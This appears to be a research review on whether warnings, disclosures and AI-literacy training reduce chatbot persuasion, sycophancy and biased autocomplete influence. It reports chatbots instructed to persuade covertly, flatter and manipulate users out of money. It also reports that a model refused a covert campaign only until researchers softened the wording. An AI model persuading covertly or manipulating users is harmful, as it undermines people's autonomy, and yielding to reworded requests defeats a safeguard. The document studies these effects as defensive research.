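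However, the comparison is too imprecise to establish that the two warnings work equally well. The margin of error on the difference, calculated from the reported test, is about 3 points either way, so naming the chatbot's position could nearly double the protection or remove most of it. The older research gives some independent support that detail adds little, since warning people of intent, of topic and position, or of all three reduced persuasion by similar amounts.

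Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, two to three times as much as either of Orchinik and Rand's warnings. The disclosure's extra detail may not explain the difference, because the British experiment also used a different model, policies chosen because people are easy to persuade on them, and a banner that stayed in view. There was probably also more persuasion to prevent. No experiment has yet compared a warning with a disclosure that includes the full text of the chatbot's instructions.

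Two general messages also produced different results. Orchinik and Rand's warning worked, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's even-handed notice did not, although the chatbot in the housing experiment ran on the same model as the one in the other study, GPT-4.1. One chatbot argued about housing policy and the other about economic facts, but the most likely reason for the different results is the wording of the messages. The notice that failed presented bias as a flaw that remained despite the designers' efforts, while the warning that worked raised the possibility of a motive.

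| What people learned before the conversation | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | None detected |
| AI may be biased by accident (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | None detected |
| People can instruct AI to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | 1.8 and 3.2 points less |
| The same, and which side this chatbot will take (Orchinik and Rand) | 3.5 points less |
| This chatbot's aim, method and orders to hide its aim (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | 6.8 points less |
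| This chatbot favours the party you oppose (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 23 to 28% less |

In these experiments, people resisted persuasion when they had reason to think the chatbot favored, or might favor, one side. Hearing that it was a machine or that it made mistakes was not enough. Common chat-window reminders such as "check important information" may therefore do little against persuasion, though none of these experiments tested that wording or a warning about sycophancy.

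### Who would deliver each warning

An intent disclosure has to come from someone who knows the chatbot's instructions, usually the operator. An operator who wants to persuade people covertly will provide a false disclosure or none. A chatbot that introduces itself as a neutral guide to the ballot could be more persuasive than one with no introduction. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise this problem and argue that the law should make these disclosures binding and let auditors check them.

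Even honest campaigns would be reluctant to disclose their intent voluntarily. Participants who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable than did participants who saw only the label, and were more in favour of penalising the campaign. A campaign that disclosed its intent would lose half of its persuasive effect and some of its reputation, which would put it at a disadvantage to rivals that kept quiet. A legal duty to disclose intent would remove that disadvantage among campaigns that obey the law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires only the kind of label that made no difference, so it does not create this duty.

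The company that supplies a model can detect covert persuasion more easily than the public can. Most campaigns and small businesses rent a model from a large developer and send their instructions to its servers along with each message. The developer could scan those instructions for orders to change the user's mind and refuse to serve customers who don't disclose them. At present, models rarely refuse such instructions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, GPT-5.6 Terra was told to campaign covertly for a policy, and it declined in only five of 1,500 conversations. In a pilot, it refused in half of the trial runs to argue for a flat tax that would cost some poorer people more, but it complied every time after the researchers softened the wording. An operator who runs an open model on its own computers would avoid the developer's checks.

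An election authority, a school or an employer can give a general warning without knowing anything about a particular chatbot, so the warning covers even chatbots whose operators hide the intent to persuade. However, a general warning may come too long before the conversation to work. In all four chatbot experiments, people read the warning immediately before the conversation. Wood and Quinn included only studies in which the persuasive message followed the warning within 15 minutes, and a short distraction was enough to undo the warning's effect.

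A general warning has to be on the screen when the conversation starts if people are to see it at the right moment. The operator controls the chat window, which brings back the problem of honesty, but other companies control the browser, the phone and the app store. A browser could show the four sentences when someone opens an unfamiliar chatbot, as browsers already warn about unsafe websites. An election authority could put them next to the official list of candidates, which many people will have open when they ask a chatbot about the candidates.

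Most conversations with chatbots involve no instruction to persuade, so a general warning shown before all of them will mostly put people on guard against honest answers. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that even their disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it, and a general warning that never changes and rarely applies should lose its effect faster. These are reasons to show general warnings sparingly, before conversations about votes, large purchases or medical decisions, and to require a specific disclosure whenever an operator has told a chatbot which side to take.

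## When knowing about the influence does not reduce it

Warnings reduced persuasion when a chatbot argued openly for one side. AI can also influence people by agreeing with them, suggesting words as they write, or adapting to signals from their bodies. In studies, making people aware of these kinds of influence often changed what they thought of the AI but did not detectably reduce its effect on them.

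### Warnings about sycophancy

Stanford University (2026) reports that, in a study there, discussing a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise. They rated this chatbot as no less objective than one that did not flatter them. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said that users know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". If this lack of awareness were the whole problem, telling people about the effect should help.

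In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings reduce a chatbot's influence. They recruited 2,610 people who had been through a real dispute, such as one about excluding someone. Each person discussed the dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and another saw a notice that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third group saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. A fourth saw the same warning with an added statement that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

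The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any outcome. The table shows the effects of the two sycophancy banners relative to no banner, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Sycophancy banner | Sycophancy banner with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
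| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Intention to repair the conflict | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The banners produced statistically significant changes in trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to return, but not in people's view of their own conduct or their intention to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore conclude that the banners shifted perceptions without reducing influence.

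The results for intention to repair support this better than those for belief in being right. That belief fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, nearly as much as perceived objectivity did, with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way. The data therefore can't show that the banners affected one more than the other. The researchers had also decided before the experiment to call a banner ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. Of the four results for the sycophancy banners in the last two rows, only the longer banner's effect on intention to repair met that standard.

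*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that researchers have used "sycophancy" for several behaviours, including agreeing with false claims, endorsing what someone did in a conflict and supporting a user's politics. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which labels did not stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions, so warnings can fail for politics as well as for conflicts.

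It is less clear how much harm ordinary sycophancy does. The model in the banner experiment had instructions to side with the user every time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which the standard model was measurably sycophantic, yet on average its advice made people's choices more alike, and more accurate where there was a right answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the convergence. A chatbot that flatters its users but also informs them can still improve their decisions, at least outside politics and personal conflicts, where the paper says flattery may outweigh the information.

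### Biased writing assistants

A writing assistant can shift people's opinions by completing their sentences, without arguing with them. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch, a Cornell doctoral student, asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant was biased for or against social media were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

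In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) describe two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an AI assistant suggested completions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards that side. A control group's attitudes did not shift, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most completely disagreed that it had influenced their thinking.

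In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others right after. Neither message reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told PsyPost that the team was "very surprised" that the advance warning failed, because warnings had helped in earlier research on misinformation.

The failure of the later message also matters for research ethics, because researchers who expose people to biased AI usually explain the bias afterwards and hope that this undoes any harm. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), on an experiment by Jakesch's team, reports that 1,469 people completed such an explanation in a median of 109 seconds and calls the shift in opinion "likely transient". That may be true, but the newer result is a reason to measure how long the shift lasts.

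In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how AI suggestions enter people's thinking. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions typically appeared after the writer paused for about two seconds, which is often when someone is working out what to write next. Writers read the suggestion, decided whether they agreed and then elaborated on it, instead of searching their own memory for a point. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

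Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers adjusted for text that people had accepted directly. Rejecting the assistant's wording is therefore probably not enough to escape its influence. Someone writing about the city's driving charge might replace a suggested sentence about struggling shops with a better one of her own and never mention air quality, even though she could defend every sentence she wrote. A warning that the assistant is biased might lead her to check its sentences for unfair claims, but it would not remind her of the subjects she had left out.

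### Disclosing that a chatbot uses body signals

Headsets and watches can give a chatbot information that its user never typed. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the model received the measurements, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The headset looked and felt the same in all four conversations.

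People moved at least one point on a seven-point scale towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them. The signals may not have helped the model read emotions. Its replies contained fewer questions and more flat assertions when it had the signals, and the instructions to adapt could have caused that change.

After the second conversation, the researchers told participants that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size. Participants' average rating of its persuasiveness fell from 3.24 in the second conversation to 1.96 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 7. But the amount their attitudes changed did not differ detectably between the two halves of the session.

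This is weak evidence that disclosure fails. Disclosure always came at the midpoint of the session, so Wei and colleagues point out that they cannot separate its effect from that of session order. The sudden drop in ratings doesn't fit a steady decline over the session, but participants also discussed a different topic each time. With 24 participants, the researchers could also have missed a real reduction in attitude movement. The signals added 0.57 points of movement, with a margin of error of about half a point. If the comparison between halves was about as precise, disclosure could have cancelled most of that increase undetected.

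The disclosure also gave people little to act on. One participant knew that the chatbot was using the signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it". Someone who learns that a chatbot is arguing for a driving charge can look for the opposing arguments, but she can't work out which sentence to distrust from knowing that it measures her pulse.

An AI can also become more influential without people rating it differently. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people moved closer to the ranking an AI recommended when it personalised its argument than when it presented the same information impersonally, but the researchers detected no change in how people evaluated the AI. Anyone who tests a warning only by asking whether people trust the chatbot less could therefore approve a warning that doesn't reduce the chatbot's influence, or miss a change that increases it.

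### Why warnings seem to work better against arguments

Differences in statistical precision may explain part of the contrast. The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested in their housing experiment reduced persuasion by 1.8 points. If the answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, that is 0.07 standard deviations, slightly less than the 0.08 and 0.09 by which the sycophancy banners lowered people's belief that they were right. Only the general warning's effect was statistically significant, because Orchinik and Rand measured it more precisely. Precision cannot explain the whole contrast, however. The intent disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested reduced persuasion by 6.8 points, or about 0.27 standard deviations on the same assumption, and the banner experiment was large enough to detect an effect of that size.

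Another possible explanation is that people can argue against a case for rent control but not against being told that their feelings make sense. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy works by making people feel understood and cared for, and their banners did not detectably change those feelings. They also cite older research in which flattery still influenced people's behaviour after they had recognised it as insincere. This evidence fits the explanation but does not test it. A test would need to change how understood people feel while keeping the chatbot's advice the same.

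In an exploratory analysis, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that a sycophantic model was less likely than a non-sycophantic one to mention the other person in a conflict or consider their perspective. A banner about sycophancy doesn't supply the missing perspective. The idea that this omission causes the harm is still conjecture, but it would be easy to test by having the chatbot describe the other person's side while remaining just as warm.

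Warnings may also work best when they help people keep a view they already hold. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, accusations of bias helped people hold on to mistaken beliefs about the economy. But someone who takes a sycophancy warning seriously has to doubt a view that flatters them. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it does not account for the writing experiments, in which people of all political leanings shifted their attitudes, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

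There is better evidence that writing something oneself adds to the influence. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that suggestions had less effect when people read them as static text than when the assistant offered similar ones during writing. This supports the idea that people persuade themselves partly by putting the biased view into their own essays. To establish that this is also why the warnings failed, researchers would have to show that the same warning protects people who only read the suggestions.

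People's tendency to overlook influence on themselves is well documented, but it may not explain why the warnings failed. Ibrahim and colleagues point to the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. People can easily dismiss a general warning banner as applying to others. A stronger test would be to show people how their own answers changed during a conversation and then measure whether they resisted influence in the next one.

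The wording of the banners may matter too. The British intent disclosure told people that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion" and named the position. The sycophancy banners said only that the chatbot "may" agree with people when they were wrong, although the researchers had instructed it to take the user's side. An equivalent banner would have said, "This chatbot has been instructed to tell you that you were right." The experiment did not test such a banner, so it cannot show whether flattery works despite any warning or only despite vague ones.

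*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. A sycophantic chatbot could still make these users very confident of outlandish ideas. Even an accurate warning about sycophancy was not enough to protect them, according to the summary of the model in *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage emotional attachment.

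A simpler example shows how this can happen. Suppose a chatbot automatically agrees in half of its replies and answers honestly in the other half, and its honest answers are right 80 per cent of the time. A woman who is undecided about a false idea asks the chatbot about it five times.

| What she faces | Chance that she ends up at least 88 per cent sure of the false idea |
|---|---|
| A flattering chatbot that she thinks is honest | 34% |
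| The same chatbot, when she knows exactly how often it flatters | 8% |
| A chatbot that never flatters | Under 1% |

Knowing how often a chatbot flatters its users helps an idealized user, who reasons perfectly about probability, a great deal. But she can't tell which replies were honest, so she still does far worse than she would with an honest chatbot. Real users don't know how often a chatbot flatters them, and they reason imperfectly about probability.

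### Protections that do not rely on users noticing

Changing the AI's behaviour would avoid these difficulties. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could include several perspectives in its answers, or ask questions that help people think through a conflict before it takes a side, but they did not test these suggestions. Wei and colleagues recommend a setting that stops the model from receiving body signals while letting people keep using the service, and logs that let outsiders check which signals it used. Their results suggest that the setting would help, since people moved towards the chatbot's position about half as often when the model had neither the signals nor the instructions to adapt to them.

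Users could also change the order in which they work. Bhat and colleagues found that writers often read the assistant's suggestions before they had finished thinking of their own. Someone writing to the council about the driving charge could list her main points first, then turn on autocomplete. Someone in a quarrel could ask the chatbot to make the other person's case before asking who was right. Both habits are untested, but they don't require anyone to recognise influence as it happens.

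## Teaching people how language models work

Unlike a warning about specific kinds of influence, a lesson on how language models work should also help people with kinds that nobody warned them about. The most direct test of such a lesson is the experiment on LLMimic, the tutorial by Fan and colleagues in which learners play the role of a language model being trained. People who took it were somewhat less likely to do what a chatbot tried to persuade them to do, but the rise in their AI literacy scores did not explain this effect.

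### Inside the tutorial

The tutorial takes about 15 minutes. Its nine tasks, four of them about persuasion or manipulation, follow the three stages of model training. In the pretraining stage, the learner continues a text by choosing among several words, each shown with its probability. The loss, a measure of the model's error, starts at 5 and drops when the learner chooses well. Two more tasks use the same format. In one, the learner fills a gap in a sentence and sees how models pick up gender stereotypes, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman. In the other, the learner continues a film scene that contains manipulative language.

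In the fine-tuning stage, the learner studies example answers and picks the reply that best imitates them. One example suggests that New York was once considered the capital of the United States. The learner is then asked for the country's capital, and New York counts as the correct reply because a model imitates its examples even when they lead to a false answer. The learner also produces a persuasive message about losing weight.

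In the last stage, the learner sees a ranking of two replies and earns a reward for choosing the higher one. One task teaches that models learn to refuse harmful requests. In two others, the persuasive reply ranks higher, and the learner sees how a model can appeal to emotion and tailor its message to the user. Short takeaways explain each new idea, and an AI tutor answers questions without giving away the quiz answers.

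### Three attempts at persuasion

Fan and colleagues recruited American adults online in December 2025 and analysed data from 274 of them. They randomly assigned each person to take the tutorial or watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Everyone then answered two quiz questions, rated their own AI literacy and talked to one of three chatbots, also assigned at random.

The first chatbot raised money for the charity Save the Children from people who had an imaginary $100 to spend. The second had instructions to manipulate people into giving it as much of the $100 as possible, without a cause to offer them. OpenAI had devised this scenario to measure how well models manipulate. The third helped people book three nights in a Manhattan hotel on a budget of $200 a night. It showed five hotels at a time, labelled one "Featured", and had instructions to push that one even if it cost more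 than the budget. The researchers counted people as persuaded if they gave any money or booked a hotel the chatbot promoted.

| Test | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the tutorial | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) | 0.63 |
| Manipulative request for money | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) | 0.68 |
| Hotel booking | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 0.52 |
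| All three | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) | 0.58 |

The combined odds ratio of 0.58 has a 95 per cent interval from 0.34 to 0.99 and a p-value of 0.045. For someone with a 32.4 per cent chance of giving in to the manipulative request, the odds are 0.324 divided by 0.676, or 0.48. Multiplying these odds by 0.58 gives 0.28, which corresponds to a chance of about 22 per cent.

The actual figure for trained people in that test was 26.2 per cent. Eleven people paid in each group, so the rates differ only because the tutorial group was larger. None of the three tests showed a significant effect on its own. For the manipulative request, the data are compatible with the tutorial having any effect between cutting the odds to about a quarter and nearly doubling them.

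### How solid the result is

The combined result depends on the analysis. Fan and colleagues adjusted for people's education and their experience with AI and persuasion, among other things, which is a legitimate way to gain precision. Without these adjustments, comparing 79 in 133 with 68 in 141 gives an odds ratio of 0.64 and a p-value of about 0.06. Part of that difference is unrelated to the tutorial, because more of the trained people happened to get the manipulative request, which persuaded few people in either group. With the same mix of tests in both groups, the gap would shrink from 11.2 percentage points to 9.5.

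The tutorial may still have worked, since all three estimates point in the same direction and 274 people are too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect. But the interval is so wide that the true benefit could be close to nothing or larger than that of any warning, so the figure of 42 per cent lower odds deserves little weight until another team repeats the experiment.

Fan and colleagues removed 37 people for failing a second attention check, which adds some doubt because the check appears to have come after the persuasion test. To pass it in the manipulative scenario, people had to remember the $100 and halve it. That scenario ended up with only 76 people, compared with 106 for the charity and 92 for the hotel. Removing people after treatment can make randomly assigned groups less alike, for example if the tutorial affected how closely people followed the chat.

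The comparison group also had some preparation. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale in both groups, perhaps because the video also discussed AI's limits. One quiz question showed everyone three true statements about AI persuasion, including that models can personalise their messages and may invent data. People who faced the manipulative request also read that the chatbot might try to get their money and that they should be careful. The tutorial may therefore help people more if they have had no lesson or warning, but the experiment did not include such a group.

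Participants knew the money was imaginary, and three-quarters of the untrained group gave some of it to charity, typically more than half. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether trained people would be less willing than untrained people to give away their own savings. The persuasion also began minutes after the tutorial ended, and there was no follow-up.

The experiment was also limited to a narrow kind of persuasion. The chatbots ran on an older OpenAI model and had to keep each reply under 150 words, about half as much as the AI wrote in the contest with elite debaters. A tutorial that helps people refuse a chatbot's pleas might do little to protect them from dozens of factual claims about housing policy.

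### Why literacy scores did not explain the effect

If the tutorial protects people by making them more AI-literate, it should raise their literacy, and people with higher literacy should be harder to persuade. A mediation analysis estimates both relationships and multiplies the estimates to find how much of the tutorial's effect on persuasion comes from raising literacy.

Trained people rated their AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 in the video group, a standardised effect of 0.27. But literacy had almost no relation to who was persuaded (−0.04, p = 0.72). Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect through literacy of −0.01, out of a total effect of −0.14. Trust in AI didn't explain the effect either, since it differed little between the groups after the lesson and did not predict who was persuaded.

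One explanation is that the questionnaire measured confidence instead of knowledge. Trained people rated their ability to select tools for programming an AI 0.75 points higher on a seven-point scale, although the tutorial teaches no programming. Their ratings of their ability to notice and prevent AI influence barely differed from the video group's. Knowledge may still have helped. Trained people did better on the quiz, but its two questions are too few to show whether those who learned more also resisted AI influence more.

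It is also possible that the persuasion tasks, rather than the lessons on training, protected people. Someone who has just earned a reward for choosing an emotional appeal may recognise one when a chatbot uses it a few minutes later. In that case the tutorial works as inoculation, and a version without the persuasion tasks would protect nobody. The reasons people gave for refusing the manipulative request slightly support this. Among those who refused, 15 of 31 trained people mentioned something about the chatbot, such as its repetitiveness, compared with 8 of 22 in the video group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and one trained participant paid because the chatbot had promised a refund.

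The tutorial may instead have worked as a long reminder to be careful. It got people thinking about AI manipulation just before a chatbot tried to manipulate them, and the short warning by Orchinik and Rand does the same in under a minute. The tutorial may also have had little or no effect, since the total effect in the mediation analysis had a p-value of 0.053.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the tutorial changed how people respond to persuasion in ways that their scales did not capture, but their data cannot distinguish this explanation from the alternatives. A better test would give one group only the tasks on how training works and another only the tasks on persuasion, then measure knowledge with enough right-or-wrong questions to tell good learners from poor ones. Until someone runs that test, a school or employer should not treat a rise in self-rated literacy as a sign that a course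 protects people, because in this experiment the ratings rose clearly but had no detectable connection to resistance.

### The hotel chatbot and the claim of better judgement

Fan and colleagues also argue that trained people showed signs of discernment, resisting manipulation without rejecting everything. Among people who paid, those with training gave more to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the manipulative chatbot ($43 against $61). When people who paid nothing are included, the trained group gave an average of about $50 to the charity and $11 to the manipulator, while the video group gave about $47 and $20. These differences fit the argument, but each is well within the range of chance, and the money was imaginary.

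The other evidence for discernment comes from the hotel test, where trained people rated the chatbot 6.17 out of 7 for truthfulness and 5.11 for social responsibility, compared with 5.31 and 4.07 in the video group. These higher ratings are hard to reconcile with better judgement, because the chatbot was far from neutral. A language model classified 23 per cent of the chatbot's sentences as relying on biased information, 15 per cent as relying on scarcity, such as pointing out that few rooms were left, and only 7 per cent as using straightforward information to persuade. The researchers had created the scarcity by giving the promoted hotels fewer free rooms so that the chatbot could use this tactic.

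The wording of the questions makes the ratings less alarming but also less useful. The "truthfulness" item asked people whether they had enough information to make an informed decision. Trained people had some reason to say yes, since they spent 9.5 minutes on the booking, compared with 7.0 for the video group. The "social responsibility" item asked about their attitude to using AI for persuasion in general. The tutorial, which was meant to protect people, may therefore have made them more comfortable with AI persuasion, but this result appeared only in the hotel test.

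Trained people also found the hotel chatbot more persuasive (5.23 against 4.44) but booked its featured hotels less often. They may have noticed the sales pitch and allowed for it, which would be a real skill. But we can't tell whether anyone chose well, because the researchers had balanced the hotels on price, location, rating and amenities, so it made little difference whether someone took the featured hotel or avoided it. The chatbot also chose which hotel to promote partly based on what the person wanted.

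Trained people rated the manipulative chatbot's ethics no lower than the video group did, with an average of 4.97 against 4.80. If training had made them better at judging a persuader's honesty, this chatbot should have been the easiest to mark down.

### Whether the knowledge people already have protects them

Many people know a good deal about AI without having taken a course. Studies can test whether that knowledge protects them by recording it and then exposing them to a persuasive or slanted chatbot. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans do two tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. In one, they learned about obscure political topics, such as a form of marriage that restricts divorce. In the other, they played a mayor who divides spare money among schools, welfare, public safety and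 veterans. Hidden instructions gave the model a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none.

The slant affected people in both parties. Democrats who consulted the conservative version took an average of 5.7 percentage points of the budget away from schools and gave veterans 5.5 more. Afterwards, participants compared their knowledge of AI with the general public's, and 40 per cent said they knew either more than most people or a lot. Fisher and colleagues report some evidence that such knowledge weakens the slant's effect.

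Their analysis does not really test this. They scored moves to the right as positive and moves to the left as negative. For Democrats discussing a conservative cause, AI knowledge had a coefficient of −0.79 (p = 0.01), so those who claimed more knowledge moved further left than other Democrats. But the analysis applied this figure to everyone, whichever version of the model they had used, and moving left means resisting the conservative version but going along with the liberal one. The estimated effect of the conservative slant hardly changed when the researchers accounted for knowledge (from 0.98 to 1.03). To show protection, they would have had to check whether the slant moved knowledgeable people less than it moved others.

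This was also the only significant result in 12 tests, four on opinions and eight on budgets. Fisher and colleagues call the findings on knowledge "hypothesis-generating", although they recommend AI education as a possible defence in their conclusion.

They found no significant benefit from noticing the slant. Among people who talked to a slanted model, 54 per cent noticed it. This analysis has the same flaw, and people answered the question about bias only after the conversations. People the model had persuaded would have less reason to call it biased, so noticing could be a result of resistance as well as a cause. Still, the finding is consistent with the failure of warnings about biased writing assistants.

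The budget conversations suggest one reason why recognising a slant may not be enough. The three versions of the model did not differ significantly in their persuasion techniques, but their replies stressed different concerns. The conservative version's replies focused on citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal version's on fairness and vulnerable residents. A user who knows that the model leans one way still has to work out what an adviser with other priorities would have raised, which lessons on next-word prediction do not teach.

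In a study of attitudes towards genetically modified food, some people who said they knew more about AI changed their minds more. Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, had 813 people in China discuss their concerns about the food with a chatbot that ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Attitudes rose from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale. In the full sample, AI knowledge had no detectable relation to the size of the change. Among the 556 people who viewed the food's risks least favourably, each extra point of self-rated knowledge was associated with a 0.17-point larger gain (p = 0.042), while each extra point of experience using AI was associated with a 0.22-point smaller gain.

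Xi and colleagues suggest that understanding AI makes people trust it, while using it exposes them to its mistakes. But people's starting opinions offer a simpler explanation. In this group, people with more AI knowledge began with a lower opinion of the food, by 0.52 points for each point of knowledge, and people with more experience began with a higher one, by 0.64. Those who started low had more room to rise than those who started high, and regression to the mean would also raise low ratings and lower high ones. A larger change was also not a failure of judgement, because the chatbot was arguing for a view that scientific evidence supports, and the researchers traced 88 per cent of its factual claims to credible sources.

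*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) used a fictional scenario to avoid differences in participants' prior opinions. The 407 participants read that a flood-prone city was planning automatic barriers and that experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts. Most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. People who rated their AI literacy higher trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow it.

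This combination is awkward for any course that mainly aims to reduce people's trust in AI. Yazan and colleagues point out that self-rated literacy may partly reflect confidence, and a confident person might feel able to weigh the assistant's arguments without trusting it and then find them convincing. Following the assistant was not necessarily a mistake, because the researchers designed the scenario to have no correct answer.

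The three studies differ on the direction of the relationship, and none tested participants' knowledge. People who call themselves knowledgeable about AI may also differ from others in age, education or confidence, any of which could affect how they respond to a chatbot. The studies are therefore not a good reason to assume that computer-literate staff or students are already safe and leave them out of a protection programme.

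### Lessons about voice assistants

Other courses teach people about persuasion directly. *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions* (Markus, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested two online modules, each about 25 minutes long, on voice assistants such as Alexa. The first explains why people treat machines as if they were human. It opens with a 1944 film of moving geometric shapes that viewers see as characters with motives, then covers the risks, such as telling an assistant too much. The second teaches specific persuasion tactics and ways to resist them. In one exercise, learners study cases such as an assistant that keeps users talking by praising them and asking questions, then plan a response.

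Thirty-six students took the first module and 34 took the second. Most were women aged about 21. All the students rated themselves on a five-point scale before and after their module.

| Self-rating | First module, before and after | Second module, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how assistants persuade | 3.47 → 3.93 | 3.37 → 4.08 |
| Trust in assistants with personal data | 2.29 → 1.96 | 2.35 → 1.92 |
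| Can recognise persuasion | 3.31 → 3.08 (not significant) | 3.00 → 3.44 |
| Can resist persuasion | 3.31 → 3.19 (not significant) | 3.29 → 3.29 |
| Can avoid persuasion | 3.42 → 3.00 | 3.62 → 3.35 (not significant) |

Both modules made students feel they understood persuasion better, and both lowered their trust. Neither made them feel more able to resist or avoid persuasion, even though the second taught them how. After the first, they felt less able to avoid it. Markus and colleagues describe this as a possible "aha" moment, in which people realise how strong the influence is before they have any way to deal with it.

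The drop may well mean that students had become more realistic. But the last three ratings in the table come from the AI persuasion literacy items of MAILS, and their average fell significantly after the first module. A school that used those items to evaluate the module would conclude that it had made students less literate. A course that only made students more confident would raise their scores.

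The study had no comparison group, and students answered the same questions before and after a lesson on the dangers, all within about half an hour. Some of them probably gave the answers the lesson seemed to call for. No assistant tried to persuade them afterwards, so the results do not show whether either module changed what anyone would do.

Markus and colleagues suggest that people need practice in realistic situations to be able to resist persuasion. A course could include an assistant that tries to talk learners into something harmless, such as sharing a made-up phone number or ordering an imaginary upgrade. To find out whether the lessons made learners harder to persuade, teachers could repeat the exercise with a new request at the end of the course and compare the results with those of a similar class that has not yet taken it.

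## Checking whether literacy improves judgement or only lowers belief

If students give in to a chatbot less often after a course, they may have learned to recognise bad advice, or they may be rejecting more advice of every kind. To find out which, researchers have to test them on good advice as well as bad.

### When persuasion does people good

Chatbots can talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the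 chatbot's claims that they checked as true and none as false.

*Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper in 2026 because the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and a code-merging error had added stray rows to the public data (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In the corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, the main analyses include 2,044 believers and the reduction in belief is still about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) report in *Dialogues on Democracy* that similar conversations reduced belief in fraud claims about the 2020 election among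 1,802 Republicans. The method can also counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging, according to Uko (2026) in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.

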